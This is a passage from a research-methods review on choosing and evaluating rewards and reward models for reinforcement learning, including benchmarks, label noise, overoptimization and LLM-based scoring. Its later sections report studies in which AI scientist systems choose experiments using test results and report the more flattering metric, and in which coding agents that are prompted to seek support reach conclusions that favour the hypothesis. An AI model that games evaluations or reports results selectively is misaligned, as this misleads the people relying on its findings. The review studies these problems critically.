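Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the better reward 65% of the time when given only the rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and 93% of the time when they could also see the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues decided which reward was better by averaging results over three algorithms and 18 combinations of settings, so a reward couldn't rank higher by suiting just one. The test was also favourable because the "expert" ranking came from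 the same task score that decided the right answers.

In a harder test, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient, and 20% for the five who didn't. The p-value was 0.042 on a one-sided test, and would be about 0.08 on a two-sided one. The reported spread for the group of five is what one perfect reward and four complete failures would give, so a second perfect reward would have doubled that group's average to 40%. The people who saw the coefficient revised their weights 44 times on average. They could have been fitting the reward to the particular clips the expert had labelled, though no longer to an algorithm.

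A reward can agree with a person's ranking and still be one a policy can't learn from. A reward given only for success, for example, may rank every trajectory correctly but give an untrained policy nothing to learn from. Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, policies trained on these models scored about 1,011, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the environment's own reward. The coefficient is useful for rejecting a reward that favours crashing, but finding out which of the remaining rewards work still requires training policies on them.

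### What would settle the question

A decisive study could start with a task that has a trusted score and a pool of 100 candidate rewards. Designers would pick a favourite using one algorithm and one group of settings. Researchers would then train new policies on the favourite, on a reward drawn at random from the pool, and on the task score. They would do this first in the original set-up, then with algorithms, settings and tasks that the designers had never used.

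Suppose the reward the designers picked led the random reward by 30 points when they picked it, by 20 in new runs of the same set-up, and by 5 with new algorithms. A third of the original lead would have been luck, half would have come from fitting the reward to the original algorithm, and a sixth would remain for people using other algorithms. Repeating the study with pools of ten and 1,000 candidate rewards would show whether rewards found by longer searches carry over better or worse.

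If the chosen reward still outperformed the others with new algorithms and tasks, that would support the claim that it is a good training tool. That result would support the claim that the reward captures what people want only if raters with no stake in the outcome also preferred the behaviour it produces, judging by criteria that played no part in choosing the reward.

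## Does the winning reward model train the better assistant?

Teams that build chatbots often choose a reward model before training an assistant on it, whereas robot designers who pick a reward for its results have already trained a robot on it. The chatbot teams score several reward models on a benchmark, then use the winner to train their assistant. Training a separate assistant on every candidate would be a better test, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it "prohibitively expensive". Choosing by benchmark works only if the reward model that scores highest also trains the best assistant.

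### From preference labels to a reward model

One set of preference labels can produce a great many reward models. A team might face these decisions:

| Decision | Reasonable options |
|---|---|
| Raters | Keep everyone, or drop people who answer inconsistently |
| Ties | Discard them, or count each as half a win for both answers |
| Base model | Any of four open language models |
| Loss (the formula that training minimises) | Bradley–Terry, or a version that allows for wrong labels |
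| Random seed | Three restarts |
| Checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) | After one pass through the data, or after two |
| Benchmark | Any of three |
| Metric | Accuracy, or how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy |

The first six decisions give 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 reward models, and the last two give six ways to choose the best one.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models while varying several of these choices. Those built on a small Qwen model did better on maths than others built on Llama models ten times the size. One preference dataset helped most with safety and with staying on topic, while another helped with factual accuracy. Most developers stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best reward models were trained for two. Their results table lists only the best result across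 settings and seeds for each combination of base model and data.

Developers make more choices once the assistant's own training starts. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented assistant, the developers downloaded a reward model instead of training one, and released the version from iteration 29 of a training run.

### Which raters to keep

Dropping raters can change the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In their data, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer each prompt, on a scale up to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. They then did the same with only the more consistent half of the raters, whose ratings were about 13 points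 higher on average.

It is easy to read too much into the 18.6%. The filter removes half the raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would flip if they removed a random half. Some would, because five people can easily split three to two either way. Keeping only the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, but keeping only the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The measure of inconsistency also compares a person's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, so someone who sees a big difference between a mild and a severe prompt about self-harm can count as more inconsistent than someone who rates everything on that theme at 90.

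These ratings also differ from the labels that train a reward model, because the dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains prompts but no model answers, so nobody chose between two replies. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model. Their more direct evidence of unreliable ratings comes from PRISM, where one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

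### How benchmarks rank reward models

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, appeared in 2024. Each of its 2,985 items has a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the better one higher, so guessing gets 50%. RewardBench 2 is harder, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. The score is the average over six areas, including maths, safety and factual accuracy.

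Frick and colleagues built their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They added 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can check for correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists both benchmarks alongside newer ones for long documents and for individual users' preferences.

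A narrow lead on such a benchmark may be luck. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 table, the top two models scored 84.1 and 82.1. Some areas have only 100 to 200 prompts, so the standard error of the top score is about 1.1 points, if each area's score is treated as a simple percentage. If 20 reward models were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would beat the average by about two points. The gap would be somewhat smaller in practice because all the models are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated.

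A reward model's rank also depends on the metric. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) ranked reward models from RewardBench 2 by how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the order only partly agreed with the leaderboard. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 24 models with published scores on the original RewardBench. High scorers did better on tests with agreed answers, including questions about morality. But models built specifically as reward models tended to prefer gender and occupational stereotypes whether they ranked high or low. A developer therefore can't rely on a reward model's rank to claim that it has good values.

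### From the benchmark to the assistant

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers.

The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, while very weak ones helped less. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different line of models than the assistant or had learned from different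 prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the winning reward model's training recipe to their own model.

They also report the best checkpoint across several training settings for each reward model. This could hide differences between reward models, since one that works once in five attempts would look as good as one that works every time.

Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues showing that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as its accuracy. A reward model that gives a good answer 1.01 and a bad one 1.00 has ranked them correctly, but an assistant will learn very slowly from such a small difference.

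Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label training data, trained nine copies of the same Llama model on the results, and collected 12,190 human votes on the trained assistants through Chatbot Arena. The best copy scored 1,216 against 1,178 for the untrained original, so it would win about 55% of comparisons between them. Four of the nine scored below the original, though by less than the margin of error. The best predictor of an assistant's score was its reward model's accuracy on human votes. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the assistants' results, and the correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when they gave most weight to each reward model's weakest subjects. How well a reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots had almost no correlation with the assistants' results, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively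 with them.

Nine assistants are too few to settle much, since a correlation of 0.77 across nine points has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also looked at 74 combinations of metric and subject. If these were independent, luck alone would produce at least one correlation that high in about 43% of such studies. The combinations overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, and accuracy did well in many subjects at once. The negative result for RewardBench is no more certain, because Frick and colleagues chose popular reward models that already scored well on it, and small errors can reverse the order of models whose scores are so close.

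Other comparisons show the same gap between selection and training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better results, but that models of similar accuracy could produce quite different assistants. Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of PPO training. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. These values are consistent with ranking only six reward models. If there were only six, a correlation of at least 0.37 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

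### Two reward models with the same score

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The two scored almost the same on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro to check the reasons behind each correct choice.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
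| Accuracy, PPE | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, PPE | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly scores the sympathetic reply higher, but it does so because the reply has bullet points. An assistant trained on that score could learn to use bullet points instead of expressing sympathy.

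When Lai and colleagues trained the same assistant with each reward model, the reward rose steadily both times. The assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Unsound reasons are a plausible cause, but the two reward models also differ in other ways. The assistant was a Qwen3 model, so it was more closely related to Qwen3-14B than to RRM-32B, and Malik and colleagues had found that this kind of relationship matters.

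In a similar comparison, the reward model that did better on the benchmark also trained the better agent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trained a search agent with two reward models. With the more accurate one, the share of the agent's searches that an independent judge rated highly rose from 19% to 40%. With the other, it ended about ten percentage points lower. A useless benchmark would rank two reward models correctly half the time, so this result adds only a little support for the benchmark.

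### Wrong labels and steady accuracy

A reward model's accuracy may also be a poor measure of damage to its training labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of a dataset's comparisons, then trained two kinds of reward model on the results. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, the smaller model still got more than 61% right. But the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers had halved by the time 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

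The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the formula gives a score gap of 1. If 30% of labels are then swapped at random, A wins 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 59%, of the recorded comparisons, and the gap falls to 0.37. A still scores higher, so accuracy holds up. Best-of-n selection would hold up too, since dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which answer scores highest. In practice, though, smaller gaps make it easier for other errors to reverse the order.

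Wu also tested selection directly, with 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of choosing answers by reward score shrank as label corruption grew, and it vanished at 50%. At that level the labels contain no information, and accuracy had also fallen to chance. Readers of Wu's abstract could miss this and conclude that a reward model can lose all its value with no sign in its accuracy, because the abstract reports the vanished benefit soon after saying that accuracy barely changed. Wu judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the clean labels, not with people, so the test measures how far the models trained on corrupted labels depart from that model.

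Two of Wu's other results are more worrying. Even the reward model trained on half-swapped labels gave its chosen answers rising scores as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Errors also did more harm on close calls, where people probably make most of their mistakes. Swapping the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps reversed about 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest comparisons.

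Cleaner labels can improve the finished assistant. *CleanRM* (2026) compared reward models trained on noisy safety labels with and without noise correction. One assistant's score on a safety test rose from 0.665 without correction to 0.727 with one of the better correction methods.

### Optimising an imperfect score

Reward models that give similar ratings on test data can differ in how they rate the answers that training produces. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by training reward models on the same preferences from different random seeds. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test answers. But when the researchers trained an assistant to score highly on one of them, its scores on the others often improved less. Averaging several reward models helped, especially if their training had differed from the earliest stage onward. It didn't remove the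 problem, because the models shared some mistakes. For example, they all overrated answers written as lists.

An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), measured how this goes wrong. One large reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for people and labelled the data. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, this curve fitted the gold score:

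gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls back to 0 when d is 4. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall.

Part of the gap between score and quality comes from the same selection effect that inflates the best of 20 rewards. Suppose the true quality of answers varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The answer with the highest score is probably good, but the error probably also raised its score. On average, its true quality is only half its score.

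| Answers to choose from | Average winning score | True quality of the winner | True quality if 1% of answers exploit a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 3.32 | 1.66 | −0.08 |

In the third column, a wider choice still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the scores. The last column assumes that one answer in 100 has a quality of −2 but gets such a high score that it always wins. With 64 answers to choose from, there is a 47% chance of including at least one such answer, and the average quality falls below where it started. Random error explains why the scores are too optimistic, but quality falls only if some bad answers get very high scores.

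Newer work has found this outside simulations with a gold model. Frick and colleagues checked answers to programming problems by running the code, and many reward models picked worse answers when they had more to choose from. The collapse Lai and colleagues saw shows that writing out reasons doesn't prevent the problem. But the PPO results from Malik and colleagues suggest that many different reward models are good enough for a moderate amount of training.

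### One run per reward

One training run per reward isn't enough to show which reward trains the better assistant. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. They compared a reward for correct decisions alone with one that added a bonus if the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They did three runs with each reward and measured that dependence after training.

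| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With the bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

Judging by the averages, the bonus seems to have worked, but the difference is only about one standard error. If Mendi and Bent had done one run per reward, they could have gotten any of nine pairs of results. The bonus wins in six, loses in two and ties in one.

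Each of the six results, including the negative one, was statistically significant on its own. The tests treated each conversation as separate evidence, so they could support a claim about how one trained policy behaved. They couldn't show that the reward caused that behavior, which would be a claim about the method, because another run with the same reward might behave differently. Both rewards followed fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much runs with a learned reward model would vary.

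Which method wins can also depend on the metric and on when training stops. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compares ways of keeping a model stable while it learns maths from automatically checked answers. A method called GSPO reached the highest reward during training, but COMBO, which adds a second stabiliser to GSPO, scored highest on problems held back for testing. COMBO's score on those problems rose from 0.508 at step 40 to 0.653 at step 70. Verma had originally stopped that run at around step 50 because the model's outputs were becoming less varied, and saw the later gains only after restarting it.

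Verma's book gives two explanations of the disagreement. In one chapter, Verma attributes it to an incomplete log that ended near step 49 and made COMBO look worse than it was. In a later chapter, Verma writes that COMBO led only because the comparison stopped at step 40. A longer comparison would favour COMBO if the first explanation is right, and GSPO if the second is. Verma recommends naming the metric and the length of training before the comparison begins.

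### When a meaningless reward works

Even a large, repeatable improvement doesn't show that a reward measures the right thing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for maths, with several rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard maths test by about 29 percentage points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by about 21. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had mostly brought out habits the Qwen model already had, such as working through problems in code.

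Two replies offered less favorable explanations for the improvement. Chandak and colleagues argued that several papers of this kind, including this one, had reported starting scores that were too low, so some of the improvement might have come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the Qwen model could often complete the test's questions from the first 60% of their text, which suggests that they were in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards helped consistently.

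The replies weaken the claim that random rewards teach reasoning, but they strengthen the warning about comparing rewards. A team that tried a new reward only on this model and test could have reported a 20-point gain for a reward that contained no information. Running a random reward alongside it would have exposed the problem, as random dosing did in the sepsis studies.

### Choosing which assistant to submit

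Developers can also select after training by testing several assistants and publishing the best result. Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena made this easy for large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. The Arena's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public, that it helps developers find the version people like best, and that the simulations in the paper were flawed.

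This selection inflates a score more when each version gets fewer votes. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, about 2,000 comparisons per model gave a margin of error of roughly ten points, or a standard error of five. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with that many votes each, the highest score would be about ten points too high. A ten-point lead means winning 51.4% of comparisons, so the effect is small, but it could still change the order of closely ranked models. With a quarter of the votes, the inflation would be twice as large.

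If the 27 versions really differ in quality, picking the best also produces a better assistant, as the operators say. New votes on the released version would separate real improvement from a score raised by chance. Neither would show that the company has a better training method, because a rival using the same method with only one attempt would usually score lower.

### What would settle the question

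In a convincing study, researchers would train perhaps 20 reward models on one preference dataset, with the models differing in the choices listed at the start of this section. They would record each model's benchmark scores, then use that model to train several assistants from different random seeds. They would repeat this with a second family of assistants and a second training algorithm, and fix the rule for choosing checkpoints in advance. People would judge the finished assistants on new prompts.

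Repeated runs matter because variation between runs limits how well any benchmark can predict the results. Suppose the scores of assistants trained on the same reward model have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scores of assistants trained on different reward models have a standard deviation of 2.2. The variances are 4 and 4.84, so the reward model accounts for only 0.84 of the 4.84, or 17%. Even a perfect benchmark would then have a correlation of just 0.42 with the results of single runs. Averaging five runs per reward model would raise the limit to 0.72. Some of the weak correlations in published studies may therefore reflect noisy training more than bad benchmarks.

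Testing reward models by training assistants with them takes a lot of compute, but it is feasible. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) fixed its criteria in advance and worked with small reward models. It used about 2,950 GPU-hours to train assistants, the step that benchmarks let developers skip. Training the reward models, sampling answers and scoring them took less than 100 GPU-hours more.

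The study should include a reward model trained on randomly swapped labels and another that prefers longer answers. If people liked an assistant trained with either one as much as the assistant trained with the benchmark winner, the researchers would need to find out why before recommending the winner. If the winner did better than both, and kept its lead with the second family of assistants, developers could reasonably use the benchmark to choose a reward model for training. To claim that the winner also represents people's values better, they would need to know why people preferred its assistant.

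## How much do prompts and model versions add to the choice?

Training another reward model takes data and computing time, but anyone can make a new scorer from a language model by rewording its prompt. To score the 1,000 chat sessions, the analyst might ask a model, "Did the user get what they needed?" and request an answer from 1 to 5. The model, prompt and settings together form one candidate reward. Changing the question to "Was the user satisfied?" creates another. Five models, ten wordings, two rating scales, and a choice between showing the whole session or only the last exchange give 200 candidate rewards, ten times as many as the analyst had before. Companies also withdraw old models, so an analyst who repeats the study a year later may have to use a different reward.

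### When a language model does the scoring

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the choice of model, prompt and settings leads to a wrong conclusion. The paper calls such a conclusion "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it. The risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion if a researcher picks one reasonable combination of model, prompt and settings at random. A particular wrong conclusion is feasible if at least one combination produces it. Suppose hedging makes no difference to satisfaction, but 30 of the 200 scorers show a significant difference. An honest analyst who picks one scorer at random then has a 15% risk of a false finding. The false finding is also feasible, so an analyst who tries all 200 scorers is certain to have one to report.

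Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. They labelled the texts with 18 language models, using at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it didn't match the one from the human labels.

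| Source of labels | Finds a false difference | Misses a real difference | Reverses a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. By this measure, the smallest Llama model was barely better than random labels, and GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models. Current models are much more capable, but greater capability mainly helped models detect real differences. GPT-4o found false differences as often as the smallest Llama did.

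For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt could produce a false one. Where there was a real difference, some combination could hide it in 98% of cases and reverse it in 68%. With only the seven best models, a false difference was still possible in about 70% of cases. Those models found false differences about 27% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, at least one of the 35 or more combinations would have found a false difference for nearly every hypothesis. The figure was lower because the errors tended to fall on the same hypotheses. Confirming a finding with a second model therefore gives an analyst less protection than it seems to.

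High accuracy doesn't prevent these errors. Suppose a model labels 500 sessions with hedged answers and 500 with direct ones, and 60% of users in each group are satisfied. It labels every direct session correctly, but it counts the politeness of hedged answers as a sign of success and marks 50 dissatisfied users in that group as satisfied. Its labels are correct for 950 of the 1,000 sessions, or 95%, but they put satisfaction at 70% after hedged answers and 60% after direct ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 1,000 studies. More sessions would make the false result look even stronger.

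The error rates depend on treating the human result as the truth. If the p-value is 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with a model's labels, that counts as a false difference, though the two results are nearly the same. False differences were most common in borderline cases like this, reaching almost 70%. But errors remained common well away from the significance threshold, so borderline cases don't explain all of them.

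Baumann and colleagues also examined which choices predicted errors. Their analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, and whether a prompt included examples or detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of that explained share. The analysis tested whether one style of prompt is reliably safer than another. They could still easily change a result by changing the prompt, because two prompts can be wrong equally often on average and yet disagree about whether users prefer hedged answers. Advice on writing better prompts therefore does little to reduce the analyst's freedom.

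Human labels helped more. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences fell to about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to 30% or more. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%. But a small sample misses many real differences. If the chat analyst used 100 human-rated sessions instead of all 1,000, the smallest significant difference would rise from 0.12 standard deviations to about 0.39.

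### Language models in place of respondents

Some researchers ask a language model to answer as people would, instead of using a log. They describe a person's age, country and politics in the prompt, collect the model's answers to a survey, and repeat this for many invented people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) tested how much the results depend on the set-up. The first study simulated 85 real people who had answered questions about racial preferences and about whether people get what they deserve. Cummins varied the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the model saw the questions all together, one scale at a time or one by one. That gave 252 versions of the same survey.

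The versions differed in how well they ranked the participants, matched the spread of their answers and reproduced the correlation between the two scales. Versions that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so a researcher who has the human answers still has to choose how to measure accuracy.

In the second study, Cummins repeated part of a published simulation by Argyle and colleagues in 66 ways. The simulation aimed to reproduce how strongly people's answers to different questions are related. Across these versions, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. By choosing the version, a researcher could have argued either that language models can stand in for survey respondents or that they can't. Researchers who simulate people because they can't survey them have no human answers with which to check how accurate their version is.

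### Asking the model what it prefers

A log can also record a language model's own choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such a log to argue that language models have values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They then looked for utilities, or scores, that would make the recorded choices likely:

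P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

This works much like the Bradley–Terry formula. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and Φ uses the normal curve to convert the gap between two outcomes' utilities into a probability. If x has an average of 1, the other outcome has an average of 0, and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

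Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the choices were consistent by looking for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The researchers asked about each pair in a separate query, so a model couldn't stay consistent by rereading its earlier answers. The low rate is therefore strong evidence that the answers follow an order.

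The absence of cycles in a model's choices is much weaker evidence that their order represents values than that the order exists. A program that always picked the longer description would also have no cycles. Forced choice can also make a weak preference look strong, because a nearly indifferent model that always picks the same option gives the same answers as one with a firm preference.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, to correct for models that favor an option because of its position. A model that always says "A" then picks each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent. This could partly explain their finding that preferences become more definite in larger models. Some small models may have looked indifferent because they tended to pick whichever option came first, and larger models may do this less.

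Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more sceptical. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they find that surveys of models' values are sensitive to how the questions are formatted. Both findings can be true. Suppose a model ranks honesty above caution and caution above speed in one format, but reverses the order in another. Neither ranking contains a cycle, but the two would lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about the model's values.

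Defenders of the utility approach can reply that people's answers also change with the wording, and we don't conclude that people have no values. Mazeika and colleagues make some allowance for this by treating preferences as probabilities and averaging over the order of the options, but that average covers only the formats they included. A sceptic can accept that a low rate of cycles shows a consistent ranking under this prompt and still ask why this prompt, rather than another, reveals what the model values.

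### A scoring step that sees the test results

AI scientist systems choose an experiment, write the code, run it and draft the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system tries several versions of an experiment and uses a language model to pick the most promising. That model has access to the results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep aside until they have chosen.

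To find out whether this mattered, Luo and colleagues took five versions of an experiment and ranked them by their results on the training and validation data, which researchers may properly use for choosing. In the original set, the test results followed the same order. The team made an altered set by reversing only the test results, then ran 200 trials with each set.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
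|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst version in the original set, but picked that version about half the time when it had the best test result. A human researcher might also distrust a method that did well in training and badly on the test, but anyone who uses the test results to choose a method needs new data to report how well it works. Both systems are from 2025. A better language model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the system would still show it the test results.

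The order in which the task description listed two measures of accuracy also largely determined which results Agent Laboratory reported. Luo and colleagues described two equally valid measures and varied which came first. With one order, the system reported only the measure listed first in all 20 runs, even when the other made its results look better. With the other order, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs and only the more flattering one in the remaining three. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cherry-picking.

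Readers would have trouble spotting any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find the flawed papers in a set where half had a known flaw. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

### Agents as analysts

Earlier many-analyst studies recruited dozens of research teams. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) instead used AI agents, built on four language models, to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the football red-card records. They specified in advance what the agents had to estimate. The prompts ranged from one that described the hypothesis as implausible to one that openly encouraged a search for significant results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the second of these prompts than with the first, depending on the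 dataset. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses with the most aggressive prompt and 23% of those with a neutral one. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in support between prompts but didn't close it.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated agents' estimates from the conclusions the agents drew from them. They used a dataset that 73 human teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code and Codex each completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with a prompt that told them to select the defensible results closest to the hypothesis.

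| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimates that significantly supported it | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |

Claude Code's conclusions changed far more than its estimates, so checking only the regressions would have missed most of the effect. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. In 12 of the 20 runs that sought support, the agent's plan didn't state what result would count as support, compared with nine of the neutral runs. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. They account for at most 12 of the 18 favourable conclusions, so at least six of the eight support-seeking runs with a rule also supported the hypothesis. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. Writing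 down a rule doesn't help much if the agent can choose one that is easy to meet or interpret it loosely later.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that gave the agent only a belief, that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. It produced no detectable change in the average estimates and little change in the conclusions. A month later, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that a stated belief was enough to shift the estimates on the same immigration question. Agents with pro-immigration and anti-immigration beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 among 42 human teams with known views. The agents still differed by 0.008 after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

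The two studies used different procedures. Miao and colleagues required each agent to try 100 analyses in ten rounds, with all earlier results in view, and then report one. They compared agents given opposite beliefs, whose results were nearly identical in the first round and drifted apart as the search went on. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt, which should produce a smaller difference. The studies also used different model versions, so it isn't possible to say which of these differences mattered most. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect of belief alone, which suggests that a long search may be what allows a belief to influence the result.

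The agents' choices resembled an analyst's choice between two rewards. Analyses that measured immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country tended to find a negative effect, while those that counted new arrivals tended to find a positive one. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs counted new arrivals more often. Both measures are reasonable, so reviewers had little reason to object to either. Across four research questions, 86% of the reported analyses passed an AI review for major errors. The AI reviewer saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

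### Showing the analyses that the agent didn't report

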